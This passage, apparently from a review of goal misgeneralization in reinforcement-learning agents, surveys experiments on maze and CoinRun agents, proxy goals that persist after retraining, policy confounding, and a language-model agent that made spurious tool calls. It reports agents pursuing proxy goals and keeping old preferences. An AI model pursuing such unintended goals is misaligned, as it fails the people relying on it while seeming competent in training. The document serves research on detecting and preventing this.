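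Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must also track cheese in other ways. The edits worked less well for squares far from the route to the top right corner. When the researchers swapped in activity from a maze with cheese at the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right anyway. The mouse seems to treat the edit like cheese and to ignore it where it would ignore real cheese.

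Another experiment fits this interpretation. The researchers recorded the layer's activity at the start of a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference at every later step. In 100 mazes, this greatly lowered the agent's probability of turning toward the cheese at the decision square. Subtracting the difference often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the image. Adding it had no effect, perhaps because the network already detects the cheese and a stronger signal doesn't change its behavior.

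In a comment on the project's first write-up, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, a reader asked why anyone should call channel 55 part of a motivation to seek cheese when it might only encode where the cheese is. One of the researchers replied that "motivation" is shorthand for whatever part of the computation draws the mouse toward a target, so moving the target counts as changing the motivation. The reader's description seems more careful, because all of these edits make sense if the 11 channels encode only a location. The edits show that the network represents where the right goal is and sometimes acts on that information, but they don't show that anything in the network marks cheese as the thing to pursue.

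### Near cheese and far cheese

The mouse often goes to the cheese instead of the corner. Mini and colleagues ran the n = 5 network on 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and cheese outside the training region. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model using three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "yes." The researchers also fitted the model to the networks with n from 3 to 15. A negative coefficient means a greater distance makes the mouse less likely to reach the cheese.

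| Distance | Accuracy without it | Coefficient in the 13 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to the top right corner, in a straight line | 75.9% | Negative in all 13 |
| Decision square to cheese, in steps | 81.9% | Negative in all 13 |
| Decision square to cheese, in a straight line | 81.7% | Negative in 9, zero in 3, positive in 1 |

The strongest predictor of whether the mouse goes to the cheese is how close the cheese lies to the corner in a straight line. An agent that discounts later rewards should instead respond to the number of steps, because the mouse can't walk through walls. In one maze from the first write-up, the mouse made a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, but in another it refused a two-square detour for cheese farther away.

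The mouse's use of the cheese's position therefore depends on the situation. Mini and colleagues describe the network as having several goals that depend on context. A more modest description is that one network combines signals for different directions, and the cheese contributes less when the scene looks less like training. The evidence so far fits both. The effect of the third distance in the table is less well established than the effects of the other two, since it disappears or reverses in some networks.

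*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023) examines the last convolutional layer of the same network, where several channels seem to mean "go up" or "go right." When the "go right" channel was strongly active at a decision square, the cheese lay to the right in 98% of mazes with the cheese in the training region, but in only 33% of mazes with the cheese elsewhere. The mouse went right in 98% of cases either way. With the cheese outside the training region, the channel mostly indicated the direction of the corner, although earlier layers still encoded where the cheese was.

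In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner, setting a similar "go up" channel to zero raised the share in which the mouse found the cheese from 40% to 52%. This shows that the channel affects behavior, but not that zeroing it released a hidden preference for cheese. The mouse starts at the bottom left, so if it goes up less often, it will come across cheese at the bottom right more often even without looking for it.

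### Is the coin missing from a CoinRun network?

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) reached a very different conclusion about CoinRun, that their agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. They tested whether an agent could avoid pursuing the wrong goal by asking for help. The agent trained on ordinary levels, while a second agent, the expert, trained on levels with randomly placed coins. They then ran the first agent on levels with randomly placed coins, and whenever it asked for help, the expert chose its next action.

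Obvious rules for when to ask for help worked poorly. An agent that asked when its action probabilities showed unusual uncertainty did so mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had already missed the coin, and rarely when it met a coin in the middle of the level. A detector for unusual activity in the agent's second-to-last layer did better, but only about as well as asking at random, and the researchers found no link between its requests and the appearance of the coin.

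To see how much better a rule could be, Trinh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two helper policies directly on levels with displaced coins. At each step, a helper only chooses whether the agent or the expert acts. One helper received the screen image, and the other received the agent's features, meaning the activity the image produces inside the agent's network. The table shows how often each helper chose the expert.

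| Helper's input | Coin present | Coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Screen image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

Both helpers far outperformed the other methods, and even the expert playing alone. The image-based helper consistently called the expert when a coin appeared. The feature-based helper called the expert mostly near ledges, apparently regardless of where the coin was. Many coins in its training levels lay on ledges, so this was a good strategy for a helper that couldn't detect coins. Trinh and colleagues infer that the features contain no information about the coin, since the helper would otherwise have used it.

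This evidence is indirect because the helper was trained to earn reward, not to report the coin's position. If asking at ledges already brings in most of the coins, the helper gains little from also learning to extract a faint coin signal. The coin's position may therefore be present in a form that the helper didn't learn to read from reward alone. A probe trained to predict that position would be under much stronger training pressure to find it.

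The feature-based helper's two rates are also hard to interpret. They differ by more than a factor of two, so its requests were not statistically independent of the coin. Other things that change when a coin is present, such as the terrain, may explain the difference. But if coins often lie on ledges, a helper that looks for ledges might be expected to ask more often with a coin present, and this one asked less often. Comparing pairs of scenes that differ only in the coin would remove this ambiguity.

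The choice of layer matters too. The detector read the agent's second-to-last layer, and the helper probably did the same. By then, a network may have discarded information it encoded earlier. The cheese channels in the maze network are about halfway through, and the coin feature that *Understanding RL Vision* describes is in the third of five convolutional layers.

The agent with that coin feature had trained with every coin at the end of the level, so the feature counts against any general claim that a network won't encode a coin whose position never varies. Both results could still be right, because the agents trained on slightly different versions of CoinRun and the feature may partly depend on the wall beside the coin.

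The agents' behavior also suggests that the coin may have a small influence. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would run into the coin if it were invisible. Even their agent trained with no variation in the coin's position missed visible coins less often than this baseline. If nothing in the network depended on the coin, seeing it would make no difference. Armstrong and colleagues' agent did slightly better than a program that ignores the screen, which also hints at some influence. But Shah and colleagues' agent earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, so the influence may be close to zero in some networks.

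The safest reading of Trinh and colleagues' result is that the features given to their helper contained little information about the coin that the helper could easily use. The stronger claim, that the agent does not represent the coin at all, would require probes at every layer to fail to recover the coin's position on levels where it is independent of the walls and ledges. If any probe succeeded, activation patching could test whether the policy uses that information.

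### The critic's wall and the actor's direction

An agent with both an actor and a critic can learn two wrong goals at once. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

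The actor's proxy was moving right, while the critic's was being at the end wall. In a typical episode with an end wall the character could pass through, the critic's estimate peaked when the character stood just to the left of the wall, where the coin usually is, but the character kept running through it.

A likely reason is that the critic and the actor compute different things. The critic predicts future reward, and distant rewards count for less, so its prediction depends on how close the end of the level is. The wall is a good sign of that. The actor only picks the next move, and moving right is nearly always correct in CoinRun, whether or not the wall is in view.

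Garcin and colleagues found a similar specialization in Procgen agents whose actor and critic had separate networks. Compared with a shared representation, the critic's representation had 324% more information about whether two moments were consecutive, but 48% less about which action led from one moment to the next. The actor's representation had 23% more information about the action, but 96% less about whether the moments were consecutive. These agents trained and played on ordinary levels, so the result helps explain how different proxies could arise but doesn't show that they do.

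The actor and critic can learn different proxies without having different representations. In Langosco and colleagues' agents, they were separate output networks on top of one shared convolutional network, so both could use the same features for walls, coins and obstacles but weight them differently. Neither was trained on passable walls, so their disagreement about them shows only how each generalizes to an unfamiliar scene.

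The split does affect how much one can learn from the critic. *Understanding RL Vision* identified its coin feature through the critic's estimate, which rose when the coin was visible. In Langosco and colleagues' agent, the critic's estimate seemed not to depend on the coin, although their attribution maps occasionally highlighted it. Because the coin and the wall always appear together in training, critics from different training runs may weight them differently. Either way, the critic's estimate doesn't reveal where the character will go. Langosco and colleagues add that an actor could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true values.

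### Does a little variation force a network to encode the goal?

One hypothesis that would explain both the cheese channels and the missing coin is that the network can leave the goal object out of its representation if the goal is always in the same place in training, but has to encode the object to find it if the place varies even a little.

A mouse that heads for the top right corner instead of the cheese plausibly still represents the cheese. According to the notes on the maze generator in *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, every square with two even coordinates is open, including the top right corner. A 5 × 5 region in that corner therefore has at least nine open squares where the cheese could be. A mouse that couldn't detect the cheese would have to search them, and without memory it couldn't keep track of where it had already looked. With the same discount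 as in CoinRun, twenty extra steps would reduce its reward by about 2%, and longer searches would reduce it more.

The behavior of the other maze networks offers some support. Mini and colleagues report that the networks with n = 1 and n = 2 never pursued cheese outside the top right 5 × 5 squares, whereas networks trained on larger regions sometimes did. The cheese did move when n = 2, but a mouse that always goes to the corner will still nearly always get it or end up one step away. One square in a 2 × 2 corner is always a wall, and the cheese can only be in the corner itself or right beside it. If only one neighboring square is open, the mouse has to cross it to reach the corner.

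The hypothesis should therefore say that variation matters when it reduces the reward for pursuing the proxy goal. Even then, "force" is too strong. The corner-game agents that Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained with 1% distinguishing levels still favored the corner. The behavioral results don't show whether those agents encoded the cheese without pursuing it, as the n = 5 network often does, or didn't encode it because it affected so little of their reward.

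The other half of the hypothesis is easier to defend because it is only a claim that a network *can* omit a goal that never moves. The coin feature in *Understanding RL Vision* suggests that some networks encode such a goal anyway. A coin coming into view indicates that reward is near, which is useful to a critic even if the actor never needs it.

Comparing the two main studies can't settle the question, because they differ in far more than how much the goal's position varied. The mouse sees its whole maze, while the CoinRun character sees only its surroundings. Mini and colleagues altered activity in the middle of a network, while Trinh and colleagues used a helper's choices to infer what was missing. Either study could have reached the opposite conclusion with a different method.

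A controlled experiment would train the same network in one game and change only how much the goal's position varies. Researchers could use the maze regions from n = 1 to n = 15, with several training runs for each size and the same number of levels and steps in every run. They would test all the networks on the same new mazes, with the cheese equally likely to be on any open square. Probes would measure how well each layer encodes the cheese's position. Untrained networks would provide a baseline, since the image shows the cheese and even random weights may preserve some information about its position.

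Swapping the network's activity between mazes that differ only in the position of the cheese would show whether the actor uses that position. Researchers should repeat the swap with the cheese at different distances from the corner and measure the effect on the critic separately. If the hypothesis is right, both the probe's accuracy and the effect of the swap should rise once the region is large enough that going to the corner reduces reward. If the probe is equally accurate for every region size but the effect of the swap grows, variation teaches the network to use information it would have encoded anyway.

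Abdel Sadek and colleagues' dish game would make a good second test, because the cheese and dish can be anywhere in the maze, so no fixed location can stand in for the goal. Researchers could vary the share of levels in which the two are apart and check at what share the network encodes the cheese independently of the dish. They should leave out levels where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, since it learns nothing from these about which object matters. In CoinRun, they could compare coins fixed at the end with coins spread over the last 20% of the level, as in Shah and colleagues' study.

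Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Mini and colleagues examined the inner layers of only the n = 5 network and analyzed only the behavior of the others. Since all 15 networks already exist, a first version of the maze experiment would need no new training. But with one network per region size, it couldn't separate the effect of region size from random variation between training runs.

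## Does wider training remove a misleading cue or only outweigh it?

Suppose a mouse has learned to run to the corner of a maze, and further training with the cheese in other places teaches it to go to the cheese. Its network may have stopped using the corner, or the corner may still influence every move, but less than the cheese does. Both can produce the same behavior in training and differ only when conditions change.

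### Same choices, different reasons

Let x be a score for turning toward the cheese instead of the corner, and let the probability of that turn be 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If the corner is only outweighed, the cheese might add 5 to x and the corner subtract 2. If the corner no longer has any influence, the cheese might add 3 and the corner 0. In both cases x is 3, so the mouse turns toward the cheese 95% of the time.

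Now the cheese appears in an unfamiliar color, and the network detects it only a fifth as strongly. If wider training only outweighed the corner cue, the score drops to 1 − 2 = −1 and the mouse turns toward the cheese only 27% of the time. The score is 0.6 if training removed the corner's influence, and the mouse still chooses the cheese 65% of the time. So an agent whose old cue was only outweighed should return to following it when a new shift weakens the true cue.

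A test can show whether wider training removed a misleading cue or only outweighed it only if the test weakens the true cue and leaves the misleading one in place. The robot agents that failed when the camera moved don't provide such a test, because their training never varied the camera's position.

Intervening inside the network is more direct. Erasing the corner's contribution would raise the outweighed mouse's rate from 27% to 73% with the odd-colored cheese. If the corner had no influence, the edit would change nothing. With ordinary cheese, the same edit would raise the rate only from 95% to 99%, which an experimenter could easily miss. Such edits are most informative when the agent is close to undecided.

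A third test is to retrain the agent on levels where the old cue works and see how quickly it comes to rely on the cue again. "Removed" could mean that the network no longer encodes the cue, or that it encodes the cue but doesn't use it. In the second case, retraining only has to reconnect the existing encoding to the agent's behavior.

| Test | Cue not encoded | Encoded but unused | Used but outweighed |
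|---|---|---|---|
| A new shift weakens the true cue | No pull toward the old cue | No pull toward the old cue | The old cue regains control |
| Erase or swap the cue's representation | Nothing to change | Same behavior | Different behavior |
| Train again on levels where the cue works | Reliance grows as slowly as for a new cue | Reliance returns faster | Reliance returns fastest |

The result in the last row is expected but has not been proven, and testing it requires a comparison with an agent that never learned the cue. Some cues are easy to learn from scratch, so a fast return to the cue is weak evidence on its own that wider training only outweighed it.

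### Old goals that outlast later training

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young studied what happens to an old goal when an agent trains on a new one. Their agents moved through 8 × 8 mazes to reach an object with a certain color and shape, such as a red cross. Every episode used a new maze, so layouts varied as widely as the generator allowed. Agents earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for every other step.

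They trained 12 agents on one goal each, covering three colors and four shapes. They then trained eight copies of each agent, each on a different red or black object as a second goal, which gave 96 more agents. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. They put all 108 agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one each agent reached first. The test objects included a new color and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 276 pairs. Every agent played 100 episodes with each pair.

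Nothing in training required the agents to have consistent preferences between objects they had never seen together. To test for this consistency, Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent and used the difference between two scores to predict how often the agent would choose one object over the other. They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and tested them on the rest. The scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of these held-out pairs, excluding near-ties. That figure also covers 190 more agents trained with a distractor, an object that gives no reward.

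Shape usually mattered more than color. The agent trained on a red cross mostly pursued crosses, but the agent trained on a red diamond mostly pursued red objects.

Old preferences often survived the second stage. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, and also pursued crosses. Old preferences also limited new ones. An agent trained first on a red diamond could then succeed with a red cross largely by continuing to pursue red. Its preference for red grew, and it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. When two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably.

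Agents trained on goals with more distinct features also tended to pursue more kinds of object. Training on more goals added preferences instead of narrowing them.

### A model of how preferences build up

Brown and Young explain these results with a model they call latent policy gradients. It describes an agent with ten numbers, w, one for each color and shape. If φ lists an object's features, the object's value to the agent is

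v = φ · S w,

where S is a table, shared by all agents, of how easily each feature is learned and how learning one affects another. The model assumes that training on a goal raises its value to a fixed level, 1/τ, and then stops. One stage of training with no distractor changes the numbers to

w′ = w + [ (1/τ − φ · S w) / ‖Sᵀφ‖² ] Sᵀφ.

The bracket contains the shortfall, which is the target minus the goal's current value. Suppose all features are independent and equally easy to learn, the target is 2, and w starts at zero. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond a value of 1 each. When the second stage trains the agent on a red cross, that goal is already worth 1, so training adds only 1 more, split equally between red and cross. Red ends at 1.5 and cross at 0.5, compared with 1 each for an agent trained only on the red cross. Diamond stays at 1 because nothing in the second stage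 affects it. In this simplified case, the agent ends up valuing its old goal at 2.5, more than its current one at 2.

With 57 fitted constants for all 298 agents, the model correctly predicted which of two objects an agent preferred in 87.7% of cases, again leaving out near-ties. A version that used only the latest goal was right in 77.3% of cases, so an agent's history matters. A version that ignored the order of the stages reached 87.1%, so order contributes little overall, although it does have an effect in particular cases.

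In a second stage without distractors, the old goal never appears, so an agent that still values blue diamonds loses no reward. The experiment shows that a preference persists when the agent has no chance to act on it during training, but not that it would persist if acting on it reduced the agent's reward.

Training on a broad mixture can penalize the cue in this way, because levels where it fails keep coming up alongside levels where it works. In the equations for distractors, when the old goal is present as a distractor, each update lowers its value in proportion to how often the agent still chooses it. With the same simple numbers and two goals that share no features, the old goal's value falls from 2 to about 0.1 before training stops. Going to neither object has a value of 0 in this model, so the old preference has almost disappeared.

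This calculation comes from a simplified model and assumes that the two goals conflict in every level. If they conflict in one level out of a thousand, the pressure is much weaker. An agent trained on a mixture may also learn an easy cue first and then have little left to gain from learning the true one. Brown and Young trained no agents on two goals at once, so their data can't show how much difference a mixture would make. They also used only one random seed per agent. Because they measured only behavior, the ten numbers summarize the agents' choices and may not correspond to anything inside the network.

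### Cues that the agent creates itself

In the driving example from Ding and colleagues, a designer could break the link between brightness and traffic by simulating busy nights. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes a harder case, called policy confounding, in which the agent's own habits create the correlation.

In one example, an agent in a small maze sees a green or purple signal in the first cell, then has to travel right and enter the goal of the same color. It gains 1 point for entering the correct goal, loses 1 for entering the wrong one, and loses 0.1 for every step. The agent always sees its location but sees the signal only at the start, so it also receives its recent observations as memory.

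While the agent is still exploring, it may reach any cell after either signal, so it has to remember the color. Eventually it settles into taking the upper path after green and the lower path after purple. From then on, being on the upper path means the signal was green, so the agent can forget the signal and choose its moves from its location alone without losing reward.

Formally, let Φ(s) be the part of the situation that the agent's representation keeps. The policy π confounds that representation if, for some situation and action,

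R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a),

or if the same mismatch arises in predicting what happens next. The left side is the reward along the paths the agent actually takes. On the right, "do" means placing the agent in any situation that matches Φ(s), including ones it never reaches by itself. An agent that enters the green goal on its usual path always earns 1. If someone places it there after a purple signal, it loses 1.

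Suau and colleagues tested this by adding a patch of ice that makes the agent slide from one path to the other. When agents were trained with PPO on the icy maze, their return rose early in training and then fell once they had committed to their usual paths. To see why, the researchers changed the remembered signal from green to purple, kept everything else the same, and measured how much the action probabilities changed. After 10,000 steps, the signal strongly influenced the agents' actions near the goals. By 100,000 steps, it influenced them only at the start of the maze.

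The agents had learned to use the right information and then stopped using it. Training on more varied levels does not necessarily prevent this. If a thousand mazes differed in length and color but the agent always went up after a green signal, its position on the upper path would still show that the signal had been green. Variety helps if it pushes the agent off its usual paths, so that its position no longer reliably indicates the signal.

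The remedies in *Bad Habits* do that. DQN learns from a stored buffer of experience. It kept working on the ice when the buffer held 100,000 steps, but deteriorated when it held only the latest 10,000, most of which came from one settled policy. Taking a random action 10% of the time solved the problem with the small buffer. For PPO, replacing 20% of actions with random ones also worked in this maze.

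Random actions failed in another environment, a corridor where the agent picks up a key at one end and opens a door at the other. Figures for a version of this corridor in *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) suggest that they failed because the layout correlates the agent's position with having the key too strongly for noise to weaken it much. The agent starts near the key, so even if it moves at random, it has the key on 83% of its visits to the last cell before the door. If it takes the best action 90% of the time, it has the key on 99.9% of those visits.

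*Breaking Habits* proposes a different remedy, which is to weight each update by the advantage (the return minus the critic's prediction) instead of the raw return. With the raw return, moving right to the door has a weight of 1 when the agent has the key and 0 when it doesn't, so the agent learns nothing directly from its failures. With the advantage, these weights become 0.006 and −0.994 for an agent that takes the best action 90% of the time and knows only its location. A rare failure therefore contributes far more to learning than a typical success, which contributes almost nothing.

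Agents trained with advantages did well off their usual paths in all three test environments, while agents trained with raw returns did poorly. However, most implementations of PPO rescale the advantages in each batch, and Suau found that this undid the benefit. Larger batches helped agents trained with raw returns in two environments but did little in the maze with the colored signal. In that maze, the agents trained with advantages also kept taking more varied paths, so it is unclear whether training with advantages preserved the signal's influence directly or by keeping their behavior varied. The three environments are tiny, and Suau draws no conclusions about larger ones.

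### Image classifiers keep both features

Researchers have studied true and misleading cues for longer in image classifiers. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) used pictures of birds pasted onto backgrounds. In training, 95% of waterbirds appeared over water and 95% of landbirds over land. The network was only 73.8% accurate on the worst combination of bird and background. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain gray, the same network's worst-case accuracy rose to 93.7%, almost as high as that of a network trained on gray backgrounds.

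The effect was larger when the background matched the bird in every training image. Worst-case accuracy was 38.4% with backgrounds and 94% without them. The network could tell the birds apart well, but the background outweighed the information about the bird.

This suggested a repair that takes little computation. Kirichenko and colleagues kept all the layers that compute features and retrained only the last one, which weighs the features to produce an answer. They used a small set of images in which each combination of bird and background was equally common. Worst-case accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, which matched or beat methods that retrain the whole network.

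The bird network had already trained on a large collection of photographs, so it may have had good bird features from the beginning. Another experiment used networks without this earlier training. Each image had a simple digit in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half, and the bottom half was the true cue. When the digit predicted the label perfectly, the networks misclassified every image whose two halves indicated different labels. A linear classifier could still read the true cue from their last convolutional layer if the bottom half showed digits or clothes, but not if it showed cars and trucks. When the digit was right only 99% of the time, the classifier could read the true cue in every version, including the one with cars and trucks.

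Retraining only the last layer can change a network's behavior much less than training the whole network does. On images whose texture and shape suggest different objects, an ordinary network chose the object that matched the shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images without normal textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%.

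Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined which features a retrained last layer used in a network that classified skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign training images showed a colored patch stuck to the skin, and no malignant image did. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64% to 86% and set 96% of its weights to zero. Units that responded only to patches lost their influence. But some of the remaining units responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one.

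The accuracies also suggest that the patch still mattered. After retraining, the network correctly classified 99% of malignant lesions with a patch and 86% of those without, possibly because it had learned to recognize pasted patches, which the researchers had to add to malignant images to create the first group. Retraining the last layer can discard a misleading cue that has its own units, but if the same unit also responds to a useful cue, the layer can't discard one without losing the other.

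For game-playing agents, the equivalent test would be to freeze a trained network and retrain only the actor's output layer on levels where the goal moves. Trinh and colleagues did something close to this when they trained a helper on a CoinRun agent's features, and the helper failed to find the coin. Agents may therefore sometimes keep the true feature less reliably than these classifiers did, especially if the goal never moved in training.

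### How often does the cue have to fail?

*Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly varied the strength of a misleading cue in an experiment with a language-model agent. It used reinforcement learning to train the agent, which could search the web or run code, on 500 factual and 500 mathematical questions. In the basic version, every factual question came with an instruction about how to format the answer, and no mathematical question did. The instruction had nothing to do with whether a search was needed.

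After training, the researchers asked the agent new mathematical questions with and without the instruction. The agent searched the web in 23.4% of cases with the instruction and 1.7% without it. The researchers then repeated the training with the instruction spread more evenly across the two kinds of question.

| Share of training questions with the cue that were factual | Extra searches caused by the cue, in percentage points |
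|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 |
| 90% | 12.1 |
| 80% | 11.7 |
| 70% | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 |
| 50% | 2.1 |

The effect was still substantial at a correlation of 80% but absent at 70%, so it did not shrink in proportion to the correlation. The exact threshold is uncertain because there was only one training run at each setting, but the difference between the top three rows and the bottom three is large.

These runs show that a broad enough mixture can prevent an agent from relying on a cue, but not that it can remove an existing reliance, because each run started from the same model, before it had learned the shortcut. Yang and colleagues also eliminated the extra searches by subtracting half a point for every tool call that a second model judged unnecessary. In both cases they measured only behavior, so the agent might still encode the cue, or use it too weakly to trigger a search.

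### What happens to the old cue?

The best argument for removal is that keeping an outweighed cue is wasteful. In the example with the mouse, contributions of 5 and −2 add up to 3, which a single contribution could supply. A training method that penalizes squared weights would give the pair a penalty of 29 and the single contribution a penalty of 9, so it should gradually favor dropping the corner. Networks do stop using information that brings no benefit, as the agents in the maze with the colored signal did. The CoinRun agents that Shah and colleagues trained with coins spread over the last fifth of each level showed no obvious habit of running to the end.

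The argument that wider training only outweighs a misleading cue is that reward depends on behavior. Once the agent follows the true cue nearly every time, the old one rarely reduces reward, so ordinary training does little to remove it. The maze networks are consistent with this, since cheese far from the corner was less likely to attract the mouse even in networks trained with the cheese spread over much larger regions. The bird classifiers may be too. Even a network trained with no correlation between bird and background had a worst-case accuracy of 91.9% with backgrounds and 94.7% without them, although cluttered scenery might just make birds harder to see.

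When the cue rarely or never fails in training, it seems better to assume that wider training only outweighs it. When the cue fails often, the evidence is consistent with its influence falling close to zero, but this doesn't show that the network no longer encodes it. None of these experiments combines a new shift, an intervention on the cue's representation and a period of retraining in agents, so the conclusion for agents is pieced together from separate results.

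The retraining test would be the easiest to add. Brown and Young's agents usually did worse briefly when their goal changed and then recovered quickly, but that recovery measures only how fast an agent learns a new goal. A third stage could return the agents to their first goal, after a second stage in which pursuing it lowered their reward. If they relearned it much faster than agents that had never pursued it, the second stage would have left at least part of the old preference intact.

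## Can choosing the environments achieve what random variety does not?

If a random maze generator moves the cheese in only one maze in a thousand, a mouse that trains on those mazes can ignore the cheese and barely lower its average reward. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) gives a general reason why random variety falls short: as the space of possible levels grows, levels that would teach the agent something can become less and less likely to come up by chance. The alternative is to choose levels based on where the agent currently does badly.

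### An adversary that moves the cheese

Unsupervised environment design treats training as a game between the agent and an adversary, a program that chooses the levels. In the regret-based version, the adversary looks for levels θ with a high regret,

G(π; θ) = max_{π′} V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V(π; θ) is the expected return of policy π in level θ. Domain randomization is the special case in which the adversary values all levels equally and so picks at random, as *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) points out.

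Suppose the mouse always goes to the top left corner and stays there. When the cheese is in that corner, the mouse takes the best route and its regret is zero. When the cheese is elsewhere, 20 steps away, the best possible return is 0.999¹⁹, or about 0.98, and the mouse gets nothing, so its regret is 0.98. The adversary will therefore keep choosing mazes like this until the mouse starts fetching the cheese. Regret in those mazes then falls, and the adversary moves on to mazes where the mouse fails in other ways.

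Choosing the levels with the lowest return would not work as well, because the adversary could wall off the cheese. No mouse can get any reward in such a maze, so regret is zero and there is nothing to learn. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in the corner game, in most training setups about 80% of the levels the adversary kept were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels. The resulting agents did badly even on ordinary levels.

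### Keeping, repeating and editing levels

An early method, PAIRED, trained a separate network to build levels and rewarded it for the difference in return between two agents. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) found that generating mazes at random and choosing carefully among them worked better. Agents trained that way for fewer than 250 million steps outperformed PAIRED agents trained for 3 billion.

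Robust prioritized level replay chooses training levels from a buffer, which held 4,096 levels in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments. In about two thirds of its cycles, it draws 256 new levels from the ordinary generator, lets the agent play them without learning from them, and estimates the agent's regret in each. The buffer keeps the levels with the highest estimates. In the other cycles, it trains the agent on levels from the buffer and updates their regret estimates. It favors levels with high estimated regret, but also gives some weight to levels it hasn't replayed recently.

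ACCEL (short for "adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels") adds a step after each round of training, making 12 small random changes to each level the agent has just trained on, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. It then estimates the regret in the edited levels and again keeps those with the highest. In the main experiments, the edits never moved the cheese relative to the corner or the dish, so ACCEL could produce more distinguishing levels from existing ones but could not turn an ordinary level into one.

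In the cheese games, domain randomization trained on about 1.6 million levels, and ACCEL drew about the same number from the generator. If one level in 100,000 is distinguishing, each method encounters about 16 such levels. Domain randomization trains on each one in a single batch and then discards it, while ACCEL can keep all 16, return to them many times and fill much of its buffer with edited copies.

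### What near-optimal regret guarantees

A proxy goal can survive ordinary training if the levels that distinguish it from the intended goal are rare. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this can't happen under minimax regret, a stricter objective met by the policy whose highest regret in any level is as low as possible. If a policy's highest regret is within ε of that minimum, its average return after training is within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the available levels.

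The proof is short. If the agent can see which level it is in, some policy is optimal in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε in each level, and therefore at most ε on average over any mixture of levels. This bound doesn't depend on the share of distinguishing levels in training. With ε at 0.01, the mouse that stays in the corner fails the test because its regret is 0.98 in a single maze.

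The guarantee is strong because it assumes an agent that does nearly as well as possible in every level. Such an agent will also do so in any mixture of levels, but the theorem doesn't show that a training method can produce one. An ε of 0.01 is far harder to reach in the worst level than on average. If the adversary only comes close to finding the highest regret, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the gap.

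The theorem also assumes that the adversary can reach distinguishing levels and that the reward in those levels is correct. Nobody has to know in advance what the proxy goal is or which levels expose it, but if the simulator can't move the cheese, regret can't reveal that the mouse ignores it. Correct rewards matter more here than in random training, because an adversary that finds and repeats rare levels could also find and repeat rare levels in which the reward is wrong.

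The guarantee weakens further if the agent can't see the whole level. If two levels look identical but one has the reward on the left and the other has it on the right, an agent that gets only one try can do no better than guess, so its regret is 0.5 in each. The adversary can always obtain a regret of 0.5 by choosing these levels, so it gains nothing by choosing a level where pursuing a wrong goal leads to a regret of 0.3. The bound becomes ε + g, where g is the unavoidable regret in the worst mixture of levels minus the unavoidable regret in the mixture the agent faces in use. A CoinRun character sees only its surroundings, so the weaker bound would apply to it.

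### From one level in 100,000 to one in ten

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both methods in the three grid games described earlier, with shares of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. They estimated regret in two ways. The practical estimate is the agent's highest return so far in a level minus its current average return there. The exact one subtracts the same average from the best possible return, which they computed by searching each maze.

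In the corner game, every regret-based method produced agents that pursued the cheese when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while domain randomization failed to. Some of the regret-based methods also worked at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three games at every share above zero, and level replay with the practical estimate of regret was the least robust of the regret-based methods. In nearly every setup, the adversary chose distinguishing levels more often than the generator produced them, which supports the proposed explanation.

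The comparison slightly favors the regret-based methods. All agents trained for the same number of steps, but the regret-based methods also had the agent play extra levels for the adversary, so their runs in the cheese games took about 80 minutes instead of 40. The extra time doesn't explain the whole advantage, because much longer training didn't close the gap at the lowest shares in the dish game.

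Extra copies of the dish in the agent's input had misled agents trained by domain randomization. The copies hardly changed how often the adversary chose distinguishing levels, and the regret-based methods performed about as well with them as without them.

The results depended heavily on which levels the adversary could reach. When the generator produced no distinguishing levels, level replay could not find any. The researchers then let ACCEL's edits move the cheese freely, and ACCEL filled its buffer with distinguishing levels and prevented goal misgeneralization, even though the generator still produced none. But a designer who writes an edit that moves the cheese has already thought of the right feature to vary, and an edit that only moves walls would not have helped.

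Even after successful training with regret-based methods, some agents in the corner game had blind spots, places where they failed to get the cheese. A policy close to minimax regret would have none.

### When the estimate of regret is wrong

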